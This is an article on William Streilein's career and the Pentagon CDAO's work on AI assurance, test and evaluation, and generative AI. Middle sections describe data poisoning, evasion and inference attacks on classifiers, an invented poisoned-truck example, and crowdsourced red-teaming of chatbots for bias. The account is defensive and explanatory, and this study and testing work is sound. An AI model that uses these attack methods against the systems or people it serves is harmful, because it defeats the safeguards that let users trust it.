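# William Streilein on AI assurance and generative AI at the Pentagon

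## Streilein's career and his research on machine learning for cyber defense

William W. (Bill) Streilein is a researcher in machine learning and cyber security who served as the first chief technology officer of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the US Defense Department set up in 2022 to speed its use of data, analytics and AI. He started in early 2022, and the CDAO announced his departure in August 2024. Before joining the CDAO, he worked for more than two decades at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center for national security technology, where he led a group that built machine-learning tools for defending computer networks. Since October 2025 he has been chief technology officer of Noblis, a nonprofit that provides science and technology services to the federal government.

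Streilein's views are of interest chiefly because he worked on the same problem as a researcher and then as an official. In 2019 he wrote that the military did not use learning algorithms regularly because it lacked assurance that they would perform as expected in operations. Three years later he joined the CDAO, the office responsible for getting the military to use them. Much of what he said in public there concerned generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and test and evaluation, the Pentagon's term for measuring whether a system meets its requirements before and during use. In *CDAO’s first tech chief Bill Streilein exits for academia*, Vincent published a farewell statement in which the CDAO's leaders wrote that he had "shaped the department's thinking on Generative AI" and had often been the office's public face.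 Farewell statements are usually generous, and the most concrete achievement in this one is that he established the CDAO's technology office.

### Lincoln Laboratory, the JAIC and the CDAO

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center in Lexington, Massachusetts, founded in 1951. Its distinguishing feature is a focus on building working prototypes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *R&D 100 Awards*. The Pentagon opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), its earlier AI office, in June 2018 under the department's chief information officer, according to the news and analysis site OODA Loop.

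Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created the CDAO, which replaced the JAIC, in a memorandum dated December 8, 2021, effective February 1, 2022. A second memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), made the office responsible for strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI, for removing institutional barriers to their adoption, and for building the digital infrastructure they need. Hicks also placed the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, under its supervision. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) pointed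 out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical milestone. Cameron Stanley heads the office now; Streilein served there while it was still called the CDAO.

### From software engineer to Pentagon technology chief

Streilein studied mathematics as an undergraduate at Austin College, then went to the University of Miami for a master's degree in electronic and computer music. At Boston University he earned a doctorate in cognitive and neural systems. His doctoral field uses mathematical models to study how brains perceive and learn, so it is closely related to the neural networks of machine learning. He worked as a software engineer for nine years before joining the laboratory. Potomac Officers Club's *William Streilein* lists his employers, including Wellfleet Communications, which made network routers, and PictureTel,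 which made videoconferencing equipment.

He joined Lincoln Laboratory in 1998, according to the CDAO's *Dr. William (Bill) Streilein*, and stayed for 23 years. There he led the Cyber Analytics and Decision Systems Group, which used machine learning to detect threats and worked on quantitative measures of security. By 2021 he had moved to the laboratory's Biotechnology and Human Systems Division, where he promoted the use of AI in biosecurity, health and human performance.

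Streilein started his Pentagon post in 2022, though some accounts incorrectly say 2023. JAIC (2022) announced on March 8, 2022 that Nand Mulchandani, its first official chief technology officer, had handed over his duties to Streilein. The CDAO had formally existed for five weeks by then. Streilein therefore took the job under the JAIC's name and became the first person to hold it at the CDAO, which is probably why biographies describe the appointment in two ways.

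In August 2024 the CDAO said that Streilein would return to Lincoln Laboratory at the end of the summer. He returned that year and advised the laboratory on adopting AI in defense research, according to GovConWire's *William Streilein Joins Noblis as CTO*. Noblis (2025) announced his appointment as chief technology officer on October 8, 2025. He still held that job in June 2026, when he joined the advisory board of George Mason University's Honors College (*Noblis CTO Bill Streilein Joins George Mason Honors College Advisory Board*, 2026).

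### Attackers who adapt to a moving target

When millions of machines run the same software, an attacker can use one flaw to break into all of them. A moving-target defense changes the system while it runs, so that the weakness an intruder has prepared for may be gone by the time of the attack. NDIA's *Dr. William W. Streilein* includes such techniques among the work of his cyber group. He was the last-named of four co-authors of *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014), which studied a defense that switches a computer from one operating system to another on a schedule.

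Earlier researchers had disagreed about the best schedule. In a 2012 study of spam filters, Colbaugh and Glass favored switching at random. Carter, Okhravi and Riordan later favored a fixed rotation among operating systems with little code in common. They assumed that an intruder must hold a machine for a while to gain anything and that an attack written for one system sometimes works on a similar one. In both studies, the attacker could prepare only for systems that the defender had already shown. Winterrose and colleagues dropped that restriction and let the attacker learn.

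Their model is a game of repeated matches. In each match the defender activates one of five operating systems, either a version of Linux (Fedora, Gentoo, Debian or CentOS) or FreeBSD, which descends from Unix. The attacker sees the choice and puts one unit of effort into developing an exploit (a means of using a flaw to break in) for any one of the five. The simulation draws the number of units each exploit needs from a gamma distribution with mean 25 and variance 10. The attacker learns that number only on finishing the exploit, and any further effort on it has no effect.

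A finished exploit always works against the operating system it targets. Its probability of working against another system equals the similarity of the two systems' code, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Linux systems scored between 0.59 and 0.87 against each other, and FreeBSD scored below 0.04 against all of them. The attacker earns nothing until it succeeds in three matches in a row. This rule represents the time an intruder needs to do something useful, such as smuggling data out over a difficult channel.

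The researchers compared two defenses. The randomization defense picks any of the five systems with equal chance, except that it never picks the same one twice in a row. The diversity defense rotates through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in that order.

Against each defense they evolved a population of 30 attacker strategies. A strategy is a small abstract machine with 16 internal states. Each state dictates which exploit to work on, and the next state depends on which operating system appeared and whether the last attack succeeded. A string of 692 bits encodes the whole strategy. After a game of M matches, each strategy receives a fitness score

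F = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_M,

where Φⱼ is 1 if the attacker earned a reward in match j and 0 if it did not. A genetic algorithm then breeds the next generation. It copies the best strategies unchanged and produces the rest by splicing together the bit strings of two parents, with fitter strategies likelier to become parents, and altering some bits at random. The team ran this for 100 generations, repeated the run 100 times and averaged the results.

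The attackers invested heavily in a FreeBSD exploit when facing the diversity defense, but mostly ignored FreeBSD when facing the randomization defense. The three-match rule explains the difference. In the diversity defense's fixed rotation, every stretch of three matches includes FreeBSD, and Linux exploits almost never work on it, so an attacker without a FreeBSD exploit can hardly ever score. Under the random schedule, 45% of three-match stretches contain no FreeBSD (4/5 × 3/4 × 3/4), and an attacker can score in those with other exploits.

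The better defense depended on the length of the game. In games of 75 matches, the diversity defense was clearly better. At 100 matches the two were roughly level in the early generations, and at 125 the randomization defense won throughout. In the 100-match games, attackers facing the randomization defense began to score at about match 40, roughly when an efficient attacker might have two exploits. Against the diversity defense's rotation, they began to score just before match 60, and their scores climbed steeply only after match 75. At an average of 25 matches per exploit, an attacker needs about 75 matches to get all three, which completely defeats the rotation.

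The paper partly reconciles the earlier results by showing that a fixed, diverse rotation suits short encounters, while random switching suits long ones. It also recommends monitoring the system least like the others, since a capable attacker facing a predictable rotation will spend the most effort there. These results come from simulations in which the defender never responds to the attacker, the attacker observes every move without error, and the similarity of two systems' source code is a rough stand-in for the chance that an exploit for one works on the other. The figures of 75 and 125 matches apply only within the model. A real defender could use the underlying comparison between the length of an intrusion and the time it takes to develop exploits, but will seldom know either.

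### The 2019 study and its cyber systems

Streilein's fullest account of AI in cyber defense is the fifth chapter, on cyber security, of *Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019). He is the chapter's only named author. The director's office of Lincoln Laboratory requested the study, which Streilein led with David Martinez and Nick Malyska.

The study was deliberately narrow. Its working definition of AI covered computer systems that augment human intelligence in particular tasks such as perceiving, classifying or reasoning. The team did "not significantly address" artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the broad abilities of a person. Martinez signed the passage that sets these limits, although Streilein shared responsibility for the study as a whole. In that passage, Martinez argues that a machine can act alone where errors do little harm, as in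 advertising, but that trained people should make the final decision in military and intelligence work, where a confident but wrong recommendation can lead to deaths.

That principle is somewhat harder to apply in cyber security. Streilein observed that automation lets unskilled attackers launch sophisticated attacks in numbers that overwhelm defenders, and he expected attack and defense to become increasingly a contest between machines, at speeds no human can match. The tools he described in 2019 still leave the decision to an analyst, and they help by narrowing down what the analyst has to look at.

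One of them, CHARIOT, searches online media for discussions of hacking. Attackers often recruit helpers and coordinate on public forums, so their conversations can give early warning. Scanners can often recognize malicious code by a telltale sequence of bytes, but conversations about attacks have no such signature, and analysts who read forums by hand miss a great deal. CHARIOT uses language-processing software to sort posts and turn their text into numerical features. A logistic regression classifier, a standard statistical method that converts features into a probability, then flags the posts likely to interest an analyst. Streilein reported that on data from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Twitter, CHARIOT found most relevant discussions with few false alarms and stayed within the limits analysts had set. His group had developed it, and the government sponsor was testing it for operational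 use.

SICADA (Side Channel Authenticity Discriminant Analysis) is a method for detecting counterfeit electronic parts, which an adversary might slip into a supply chain to make a system misbehave. A side channel is information that a device reveals through its physical behavior. Engineers record the power and voltage traces of parts they know to be genuine during normal operation, then use the recordings to train a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between classes of examples. The trained program uses the same measurements from a suspect part to classify it as authentic or counterfeit. Streilein described the accuracy as high, though a part that fails still undergoes further investigation.

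Another tool used written descriptions of software flaws to predict which ones hackers would exploit, so that defenders could patch those first. It predicted exploitation better than the raw scores of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual industry ranking of flaws by severity.

CASCADE addresses how to respond to a known threat. Responding to an attack is slow because a person has to choose among many options, each with its own effect on the network, its users and their mission. CASCADE uses models of the attacker, the defender, the mission and the network. It simulates a possible response, changes it, simulates again and keeps the changes that help, a method known as hill climbing. CASCADE uses simulation and search for defense, as the 2014 paper had used them to find the best attack.

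Streilein wrote that the process arrives at an optimal course of action. This slightly overstates the result, since hill climbing can settle on an answer that beats its near neighbors and miss a better one further away. The answer also depends on the quality of the four models, and Streilein called for better models of missions and threats before anyone relied on the prototype in real time. He wanted CASCADE to become the decision engine of CyMIA, a larger assistant that analysts could question in ordinary language, but in 2019 CyMIA was still a plan with a list of tasks.

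### The shortage of labeled data

Most of these tools learn from examples, which Streilein thought the field lacked. The chapter's other findings include the need for robust AI, the laboratory's term for AI that users can trust because it is tested, explainable, secure and resistant to attack, but he put data first. To learn to recognize intrusions, an algorithm needs a large body of network traffic in which someone has marked each item as malicious or harmless, which he called "truth-marked" data. Raw traffic was plentiful, and he cited a Cisco forecast of 3.3 zettabytes (3.3 trillion gigabytes) by 2021, but almost none of it was labeled.

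Researchers in other fields shared public datasets such as ImageNet, a labeled collection of photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Because everyone used the same examples, they could compare methods and build on each other's results. Cyber researchers still relied on the intrusion-detection evaluations that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run in 1999 on networks quite unlike modern ones. Newer collections existed, such as the IMPACT repository, but because network traffic can contain personal or proprietary information, IMPACT admitted only researchers who showed a strong need and promised to delete the data afterwards. Streilein's first recommendation was that laboratories like his own should collect, create and curate large labeled datasets.

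By 2025 and 2026, the supply of labeled data had improved more in quantity than in quality. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) covers five datasets that researchers had used widely over the previous decade: KDDCUP'99, NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15, CICIDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. KDDCUP'99 grew out of the DARPA program that Streilein complained was old, and NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of KDDCUP'99. The other three predate his chapter, so labeled data more recent than 1999 was available when he wrote. His complaint is therefore more convincing when read as being about a lack of realism and common standards than about a lack of data.

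Later assessments support that reading. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) gives UNSW-NB15 a data-quality score of 0.926, the 2017 and 2018 collections 0.704, and NSL-KDD only 0.370. Newer datasets generally scored higher, but not always. The scores reflect statistical properties such as class balance, so a dataset can score well even if its traffic looks nothing like that of a present-day network. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) still describes many traditional datasets as outdated or unrealistic.

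Part of the difficulty may be permanent, because network traffic changes with every new device and service, and a dataset captures only the period in which it was collected. Handwritten digits from 1999 don't go out of date in this way. Labeling is also difficult, and *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) describes a trade-off between dataset size and label quality, because automatic labeling is unreliable and these datasets can contain millions of samples. For the systems that run factories and power grids, *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (August 2026) found that earlier surveys consistently named quality, realism and representativeness as major constraints on credible tests of intrusion detectors.

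## AI assurance: testing a system throughout its life

AI assurance is the evidence and processes that justify confidence that an AI system will work as intended in actual use. In his 2019 chapter for Martinez and colleagues, Streilein argued that a lack of assurance kept learning algorithms out of regular military use. If he was right, better algorithms alone would not get the military to adopt AI, because it would also need to test the systems first.

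He cited no survey of military users for this claim, and his own laboratory stood to do the research he recommended. Six years later, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by defense researchers Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), gave a similar account. It attributed slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance, but also to uncertainty about acquisition and requirements, so lack of assurance is probably one of several causes.

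Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Assurance is easy to confuse with accuracy, robustness and trust. Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right on a particular test. A model that recognizes 99% of vehicles in summer photographs is accurate on that test, but the result doesn't show how well it will work in winter. Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile. Trust is the user's attitude toward a system, which may not match the system's quality.

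Lincoln Laboratory's "robust AI" is broader than robustness in this sense, and Martinez also counted compliance with policy and ethics as part of it.

### Poisoning, evasion and inference

Streilein regarded attacks on learning algorithms as a particular type of cyber attack, and he described three forms. In a poisoning attack, an adversary inserts wrongly labeled examples into the training data so that the algorithm learns the wrong lesson. An evasion attack comes after training, when the adversary alters an input just enough to cause an error. If f(x) is the model's answer for an image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

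f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

even though the correct answer has not changed. An inference attack extracts information. The attacker submits borderline inputs over and over to work out where the model draws the line between one class and another, which can help in planning an evasion attack.

Engineers can counter poisoning by removing outliers from the training data. This works only when the poisoned examples look unusual, and it risks discarding rare but genuine ones. Streilein described methods for countering evasion that give up some of the algorithm's initial performance to make it more resistant to altered inputs. A model protected this way can therefore score worse on an ordinary test than an unprotected one, and a buyer who compares only accuracy may choose the unprotected model.

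He also mentioned differential privacy, which limits what an outsider can learn about any single training record, and co-evolutionary computation, in which attacks and defenses evolve against each other. The 2014 moving-target study had evolved only the attackers.

Nick Malyska's chapter on language technology in the same study suggests how to measure the damage. Testers first compare performance on prototype and operational data, then look for a further drop under attack, which Malyska called the "adversarial gap". He warned that rigorous tests for this gap might not exist, even for testers with full access to the system and its data.

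### The 2021 submission to NIST

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on a framework for managing the risks of AI. Nine Lincoln Laboratory researchers, including Streilein, replied with *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues). They did not sign individual parts, so it is impossible to tell which ideas were his. The response extends the concerns of his 2019 chapter from attacks on algorithms to the whole life of a system.

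In the first stage, before design begins, planners ask whether AI suits the task, whether the law allows them to use the necessary data, whom the system might harm and who would be liable for its mistakes. They also consider what would happen if the system leaked secrets, gave manipulated results or became unavailable. They use the answers to set requirements, which may change as the technology matures. Testers need these requirements later because they cannot say whether a system is robust enough until somebody has decided how robust it needs to be.

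The researchers wanted compulsory training in responsible AI during design and development, like the training scientists take before experimenting on human subjects. Developers would follow checklists and document their datasets and models in a standard form. They would also check where data came from, whether it represented the conditions of use, and whether an insider could tamper with it.

Kratkiewicz and colleagues saw a "dire need" for rigorous practices in the third stage, testing and evaluation. They complained that many academic papers reported improvised tests whose results were hard to compare. They drew their suggestions largely from software testing, safety engineering and cyber security.

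One was metamorphic testing, which helps when a tester does not know the correct output but does know how two outputs should relate. Slightly darkening a photograph of a truck, for example, should not change what the model calls it. If T is a change of this kind, the tester checks whether

f(T(x)) = f(x).

Failing the test reveals a problem even if nobody has labeled the photograph, but a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice.

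Stress testing exposes the system to difficult conditions:

- Targeted stress testing uses disturbances that are likely in a particular deployment, such as dust on a camera in the desert.
- Broad stress testing uses common disturbances such as noise and missing data, and checks that the system can handle a larger workload.
- Adaptive stress testing searches for any way to make the system fail.

The fourth stage, deployment, brings new risks. Someone may reuse a model for a purpose it was not built for, or unknowingly install one that an adversary has poisoned. Outsiders may reconstruct a model's training data or copy the model by studying its answers.

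Finally, operators monitor the system and prepare to detect, respond to and recover from failures. They look for suspicious patterns of queries, changes in the incoming data and declining performance, and people audit some of the system's decisions. If the system fails, operators might switch to a backup or keep using it with restrictions. Recovery from poisoning may require retraining on clean data, while recovery from an evasion attack may involve training on examples of the attack. The researchers wanted plans for response and recovery ready before deployment.

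They also argued that no single metric would be enough. Accuracy, fairness, privacy and the consequences of mistakes have to be measured separately, and improving one can make another worse. If a more robust model is less fair, someone has to decide how much unfairness to accept, and that person is often not a machine-learning expert. They therefore called for a set of metrics that these decision makers could understand. They did not propose how to weight the metrics, which would depend on the mission.

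Kratkiewicz and colleagues counted both overconfidence and lack of confidence in a system as risks. Operators may approve a wrong identification if they trust the system too much, or ignore a correct warning if they trust it too little. Attackers can exploit either tendency by causing random errors so that users give up on a sound system, or by manipulating its explanations so that a wrong answer looks well supported. Increasing trust is therefore a poor substitute for assurance. Users need to know how reliable the system is under their own conditions, so the researchers asked for error bounds and well-calibrated confidence estimates.

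### An invented example of a poisoned test

According to the submission, tests can mislead when a team has unknowingly trained its system on poisoned data. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

A team collects 10,000 photographs to train a model that distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones. An adversary has slipped in 200 photographs of military trucks with a yellow panel on the roof, all labeled "civilian". The team sets aside 2,000 photographs at random for testing and trains the model on the other 8,000. About 160 of the poisoned photographs end up in the training set and 40 in the test set.

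The model learns to recognize trucks, but it also learns that a yellow panel means "civilian". It classifies 95% of the 1,960 clean test photographs correctly, or 1,862. It calls all 40 poisoned trucks civilian, which matches their false labels, so the test counts these answers as correct too. The measured accuracy is

(1,862 + 40) / 2,000 = 95.1%.

In the field, the model classifies 500 trucks. The adversary has put yellow panels on 100 military trucks, and the model gets all of these wrong. It classifies 95% of the other 400 correctly, or 380, so its overall accuracy falls to 380 / 500 = 76%.

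Correcting the labels in the test set would have lowered the score only to 93.1%, which might not have alarmed anyone. New photographs from an independent source would have revealed the flaw only if some of the trucks had yellow panels. A metamorphic test would expose it if a tester thought of adding panels to pictures of military trucks. Since testers cannot think of everything, monitoring has to continue in the field, where an auditor who checks a sample of the "civilian" trucks could soon notice the pattern.

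### The RAISA workshops

Streilein also promoted this approach among researchers. In 2020 he was co-chair, and Martinez chair, of RAISA3, a workshop on attacks against AI systems. Its call for papers repeated the three attack types from Streilein's 2019 chapter almost word for word, but called the third "inversion" and added training data to the things an attacker might recover. The follow-up, RAISA (Robust Artificial Intelligence System Assurance), listed him as chair and was scheduled for February 28, 2022, about a week before the JAIC announced his Pentagon appointment.

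Most researchers in the field studied attacks and defenses for particular algorithms. The organizers, who included Elham Tabassi of NIST, wanted to examine the whole system, from sensors and data preparation through training to the people who use the results. A system with a good classifier can still be unreliable if a sensor feeds the classifier corrupted images or an operator misreads its output. The 2022 program also covered ways to build assurance into ordinary software development, and the effects of robustness on fairness, privacy and explainability.

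### Testing and red-teaming at the CDAO

The CDAO had its own assurance specialists while Streilein was there. Jane Pinelis, who led its AI assurance directorate, said the goal was to provide arguments and evidence that systems could meet troops' needs (GovCIO, 2022). Jon Elliott, the office's chief of test and evaluation, said the work depended on its workforce, and DefenseScoop reported that the department would struggle to find enough qualified people.

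CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a February 2024 briefing, described guidance meant to get testers who knew little about machine learning to "an ~80-90% solution". That seems sensible for routine testing, but the remaining 10 to 20% may well include the unusual failures that an adversary would look for.

The office also tried crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. On January 29, 2024, while Streilein was chief technology officer, it opened a public contest to find bias in open-source chatbots. The contest was adapted from the bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Participants did not need to know how to code, and the prizes totaled $24,000, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots*. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran and judged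 the contest.

The bug bounty's rules defined bias in narrow, legal terms. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) quoted a brief that limited it to disproportionate effects on groups protected by federal law. The Pentagon's general definition covered systematic errors from many kinds of incorrect assumptions, so a serious error could meet that definition and still earn no bounty.

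The winner described the contest on a personal blog (securingdev, *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*). Contestants had to invent plausible military uses, such as choosing candidates for officer training, and show that the model favored or disfavored a protected group. The first 35 to produce five valid findings qualified for the prize round. The winner submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women and favored companies run by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names. For one medical research project, it tended to select young men even though the prompt asked for a diverse group.

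In one test the model picked the same three of five people ten times in a row. There are ten possible groups of three, so the odds of this happening by chance are about one in a billion, much lower than the winner's estimate of under 0.06%. Repetition alone is weak evidence of bias, because some chatbots are set up to give the same answer whenever they receive the same question. The winner's other method, changing one detail while holding the rest constant, is more convincing. It is essentially a metamorphic test, because changing a candidate's sex should not change the choice.

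The judging was less orderly. securingdev complained that reviewers rejected findings because the model used words such as "might" or "likely", and sometimes dismissed others without explanation. The organizers had no established way to classify or score findings, and they changed some rules before the prize round. This is one frustrated participant's account, but securingdev also won and praised the organizers for trying something new.

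In a later exercise, the CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence asked more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, to test three language models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. Participants wrote realistic but fictional cases, and the organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias. The exercise produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025).

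That is about four findings per participant, but the Pentagon did not say how many conversations produced them, so we can't calculate an error rate. It also did not say how serious the findings were or which model did best. The benchmark datasets that officials planned to build from the results may be more useful, because officials could use them to put the same questions to future products. The CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

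Streilein's part in this work is hard to establish. ExecutiveGov's *William Streilein to Step Down as DOD Chief Digital and AI Office CTO* summarizes the achievements listed in the CDAO's farewell statement, and testing is not specifically among them. The office has credited its approach to evaluating language models to David Jin, who led its AI Assessment and Assurance division (CDAO's *David Jin*). The Pentagon announced the medical results in January 2025, months after Streilein's departure. His earlier writing fits well with what the office did, but that does not show that he created its programs.

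### Claims and evidence in the 2025 framework

Jin also co-wrote the framework that Kapusta and colleagues published in April 2025. The other authors, who did not include Streilein, came from the CDAO, the nonprofit MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Like the Lincoln Laboratory submission, the framework follows a system throughout its life, but it organizes the work around an argument.

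Developers start with one overall claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope without unacceptable risks. They divide this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each one needs. They then test the system, fix problems and test again until the designated stakeholders accept the assurance case. After deployment they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks emerge.

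The authors want a single argument mainly because separate reviews can each pass a dangerous system. Security testers may look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither may notice that a misleading image could make the robot move unsafely. In the invented truck example, the team might claim that its model recognizes military trucks in the field and cite the 95.1% score as evidence. A careful reviewer would ask where the photographs came from, and the framework counts the origin of training data as relevant evidence.

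The 2021 submission is more specific about tests and attacks, while the 2025 framework explains more clearly who must be convinced and how. The framework does not prescribe particular tests or a minimum level of performance. It counts a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence and accept the case, so lenient stakeholders could approve a system on weak evidence. The framework's authors acknowledged that programs would need more detail to apply it.

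Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (2025) that the department was "not well postured yet" to test AI. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the CDAO to red-team models before deployment and test them throughout their lives.

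### From classifiers to language models

Streilein's 2019 account of attacks dealt mainly with classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers. A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of answers, including fluent false ones. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the general assurance process carries over to language models better than the scoring methods do.

The medical exercise supports the case for carrying methods over to generative AI, since red-teaming found many potential problems that the CDAO could turn into repeatable tests. The 2025 framework also applies to generative AI, because a claim and its supporting evidence do not depend on the type of model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) argues that without rigorous and continuing adversarial evaluation, people responsible for AI systems will struggle to judge the breadth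 and size of the risks. Lincoln Laboratory has kept working on the problem, and the program for its March 2026 workshop included talks on the security of openly available language models and on evaluating generative AI. Michael Yee, one of the nine contributors to the 2021 submission, was a speaker on evaluation. The program shows that researchers are applying these ideas to language models, but not how well the ideas work.

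Scoring is the harder part, because two doctors may disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important, while a truck is either military or civilian. In the 2024 contest, the reviewers and the winner could not always agree on what counted as bias. In 2019, Streilein described combining expert judgments to evaluate a classifier, and noted that the result depends heavily on how independent the experts are and how hard the problem is. Both factors are likely to cause trouble when people grade long written answers.

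Metamorphic testing has a similar limit. It works well when a language model chooses from a list, because the tester can easily see whether the choice changed. When the model writes a paragraph, the wording may change while the meaning stays the same, so someone must judge whether the meaning has changed. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in the output of modern models, and that testers cannot try every condition.

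The most useful evidence would be a comparison of red-team results with the errors a model later makes in service. The Pentagon's announcement of the medical exercise contained no such comparison. Until someone makes one, testers can show that a language model has weaknesses, but they cannot conclude that it is safe to use because they found few.

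## Generative AI, trust and Task Force Lima

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's study group on generative AI, on August 10, 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's public release. In her memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023), she wrote that the technology offered new opportunities and posed significant new risks. To address both, the task force had to speed up promising projects, connect scattered ones and teach staff to use the technology responsibly. It also had to work out what should change in doctrine, training and policy, and coordinate with companies, universities and other agencies.

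CDAO (2023) named Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, a member of its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, as mission commander. He had a core team of about 15, plus almost 500 contacts across the department who helped as a secondary duty, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. Hicks gave the group 18 months, a limit Lugo approved of. He said at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) that without it the group might have studied the problem forever. "Lima" is the military code word for the letter L, as in "large language model".

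### What military staff wanted from it

The task force began by asking people across the department how they wanted to use generative AI. It had about 180 answers by November 2023 and close to 230 by March 2024, from both junior enlisted personnel and major commands. Lugo estimated that in roughly 60% of cases people wanted only a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024). Others wanted to query the military's huge collection of personnel policies, debug software or assess battle damage faster. Lugo often gave the example of a chaplain drafting a sermon, for which he thought a public chatbot was fine.

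Hicks told reporters in late 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. Lugo emphasized "low-risk mission areas". Within 30 days of its founding, the task force had drafted interim guidance with two main points. Existing rules still applied, so nobody could paste restricted data into a public chatbot, and anyone who used a model's output remained accountable for it. Each service could set stricter rules, and the Space Force soon paused its staff's use of web-based tools over data security concerns.

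Hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, was one of the problems Lugo's team studied. GovCon Wire's *A Look Into Task Force Lima, the DOD’s Dedicated Generative AI Team* reported that the team was looking for ways to measure, avoid and counter it. Lugo also worried about omissions. He said a summary of the day's email sounds useful, but not if it leaves out the one message telling you to be at a meeting with your boss.

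CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (November 2023) shows how the group expected to use a model in more serious work. In the briefing's fictional example, a lieutenant colonel has to update a war plan whose annexes are too long to review by hand. The planners scan the documents, add current data from official sources and ask the model for summaries to use in first drafts. A logistics officer repeatedly questions the model about fuel consumption under the preferred course of action, and its answers cite their source documents. The briefing lists three risks: output that contradicts doctrine, misread data, and users assuming without good reason that the model knows the subject. Its remedies are expert oversight and further training of the model on human feedback. Although the briefing describes the planners as having "Too much to do. Not enough time," this approach depends on these experts having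 time to read everything closely.

### Streilein's part in the work

Lugo ran the task force, while Streilein often explained the office's work on generative AI to outsiders. In its farewell statement, the CDAO credited Streilein with shaping the department's thinking on generative AI and "AI/ML scaffolding", according to MeriTalk. Lugo used the latter term for the shared tools and safeguards, such as data labeling, that other offices need before building AI systems.

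Streilein appears most clearly in the task force's own documents in connection with a maturity model, a scale for deciding whether a language model is good enough for a particular task. The November 2023 briefing lists him as the speaker on how industry could help, and then contains a request for companies' ideas for such a scale. Companies were to consider summarization, analysis and conversation as separate classes of use, and to relate each to qualities such as accuracy, completeness and traceability. Lugo compared this to grading self-driving cars, since a car that is safe on a dry highway may not be safe on an icy mountain road.

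In March 2024, GovCon Wire ran a headline about Streilein discussing the "upcoming" maturity model. That August, the defense contractor Leidos published *National Security AI Leaders Discuss Guiding Principles, Commitment to Ethical AI* (2024), an account of a discussion with Streilein and an intelligence official. It described a five-level scale for human-machine teaming that the CDAO was still developing, and attributed the plan to the office, not to Streilein personally. The task force's published summary of December 2024 does not mention a maturity model.

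### Trust and responsibility in December 2023

On December 14, 2023, Streilein addressed the DoDIIS Worldwide Conference, a meeting on defense intelligence technology in Portland, Oregon, according to a photo caption published by Vincent. He also spoke on a GovExec webinar that day. The Department of Defense's *Trust, Responsibility at Core of DoD Approach to AI* (2023), a news story from the same day, reported his message that trust and responsibility guide the department's adoption of AI. He said Task Force Lima had identified nearly 200 use cases across various functions, and that its purpose was to understand how the department could adopt generative AI faster to support troops.

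His remarks on the webinar, quoted at length in MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO continuing to accelerate adoption of GenAI*, explain what he meant by responsibility. He was excited about generative AI because it could help the department deal with its enormous stores of policy papers, planning documents and imagery. But his office still had to work out which of the 200 ideas suited "the state of the technology", and mistakes might have worse consequences in defense than elsewhere.

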